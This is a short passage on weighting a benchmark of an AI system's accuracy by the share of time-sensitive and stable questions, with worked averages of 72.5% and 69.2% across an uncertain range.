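Using equal numbers of mutable and immutable questions makes the weighted average slightly less precise but measures performance on mutable questions much better. The researcher should not publish the plain average of 72.5% as an estimate of the system's accuracy in use, because users in this example do not ask half of their questions about changing facts.

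Reweighting also helps when the share of time-sensitive questions people ask is uncertain. By a rough estimate, 50% to 72% of the questions from one AI assistant's testers are time-sensitive. The same system would average 72.5% at the low end of that range and 69.2% at the high end. A researcher who has published the system's separate accuracies on time-sensitive and other questions can calculate these averages without rerunning the test.
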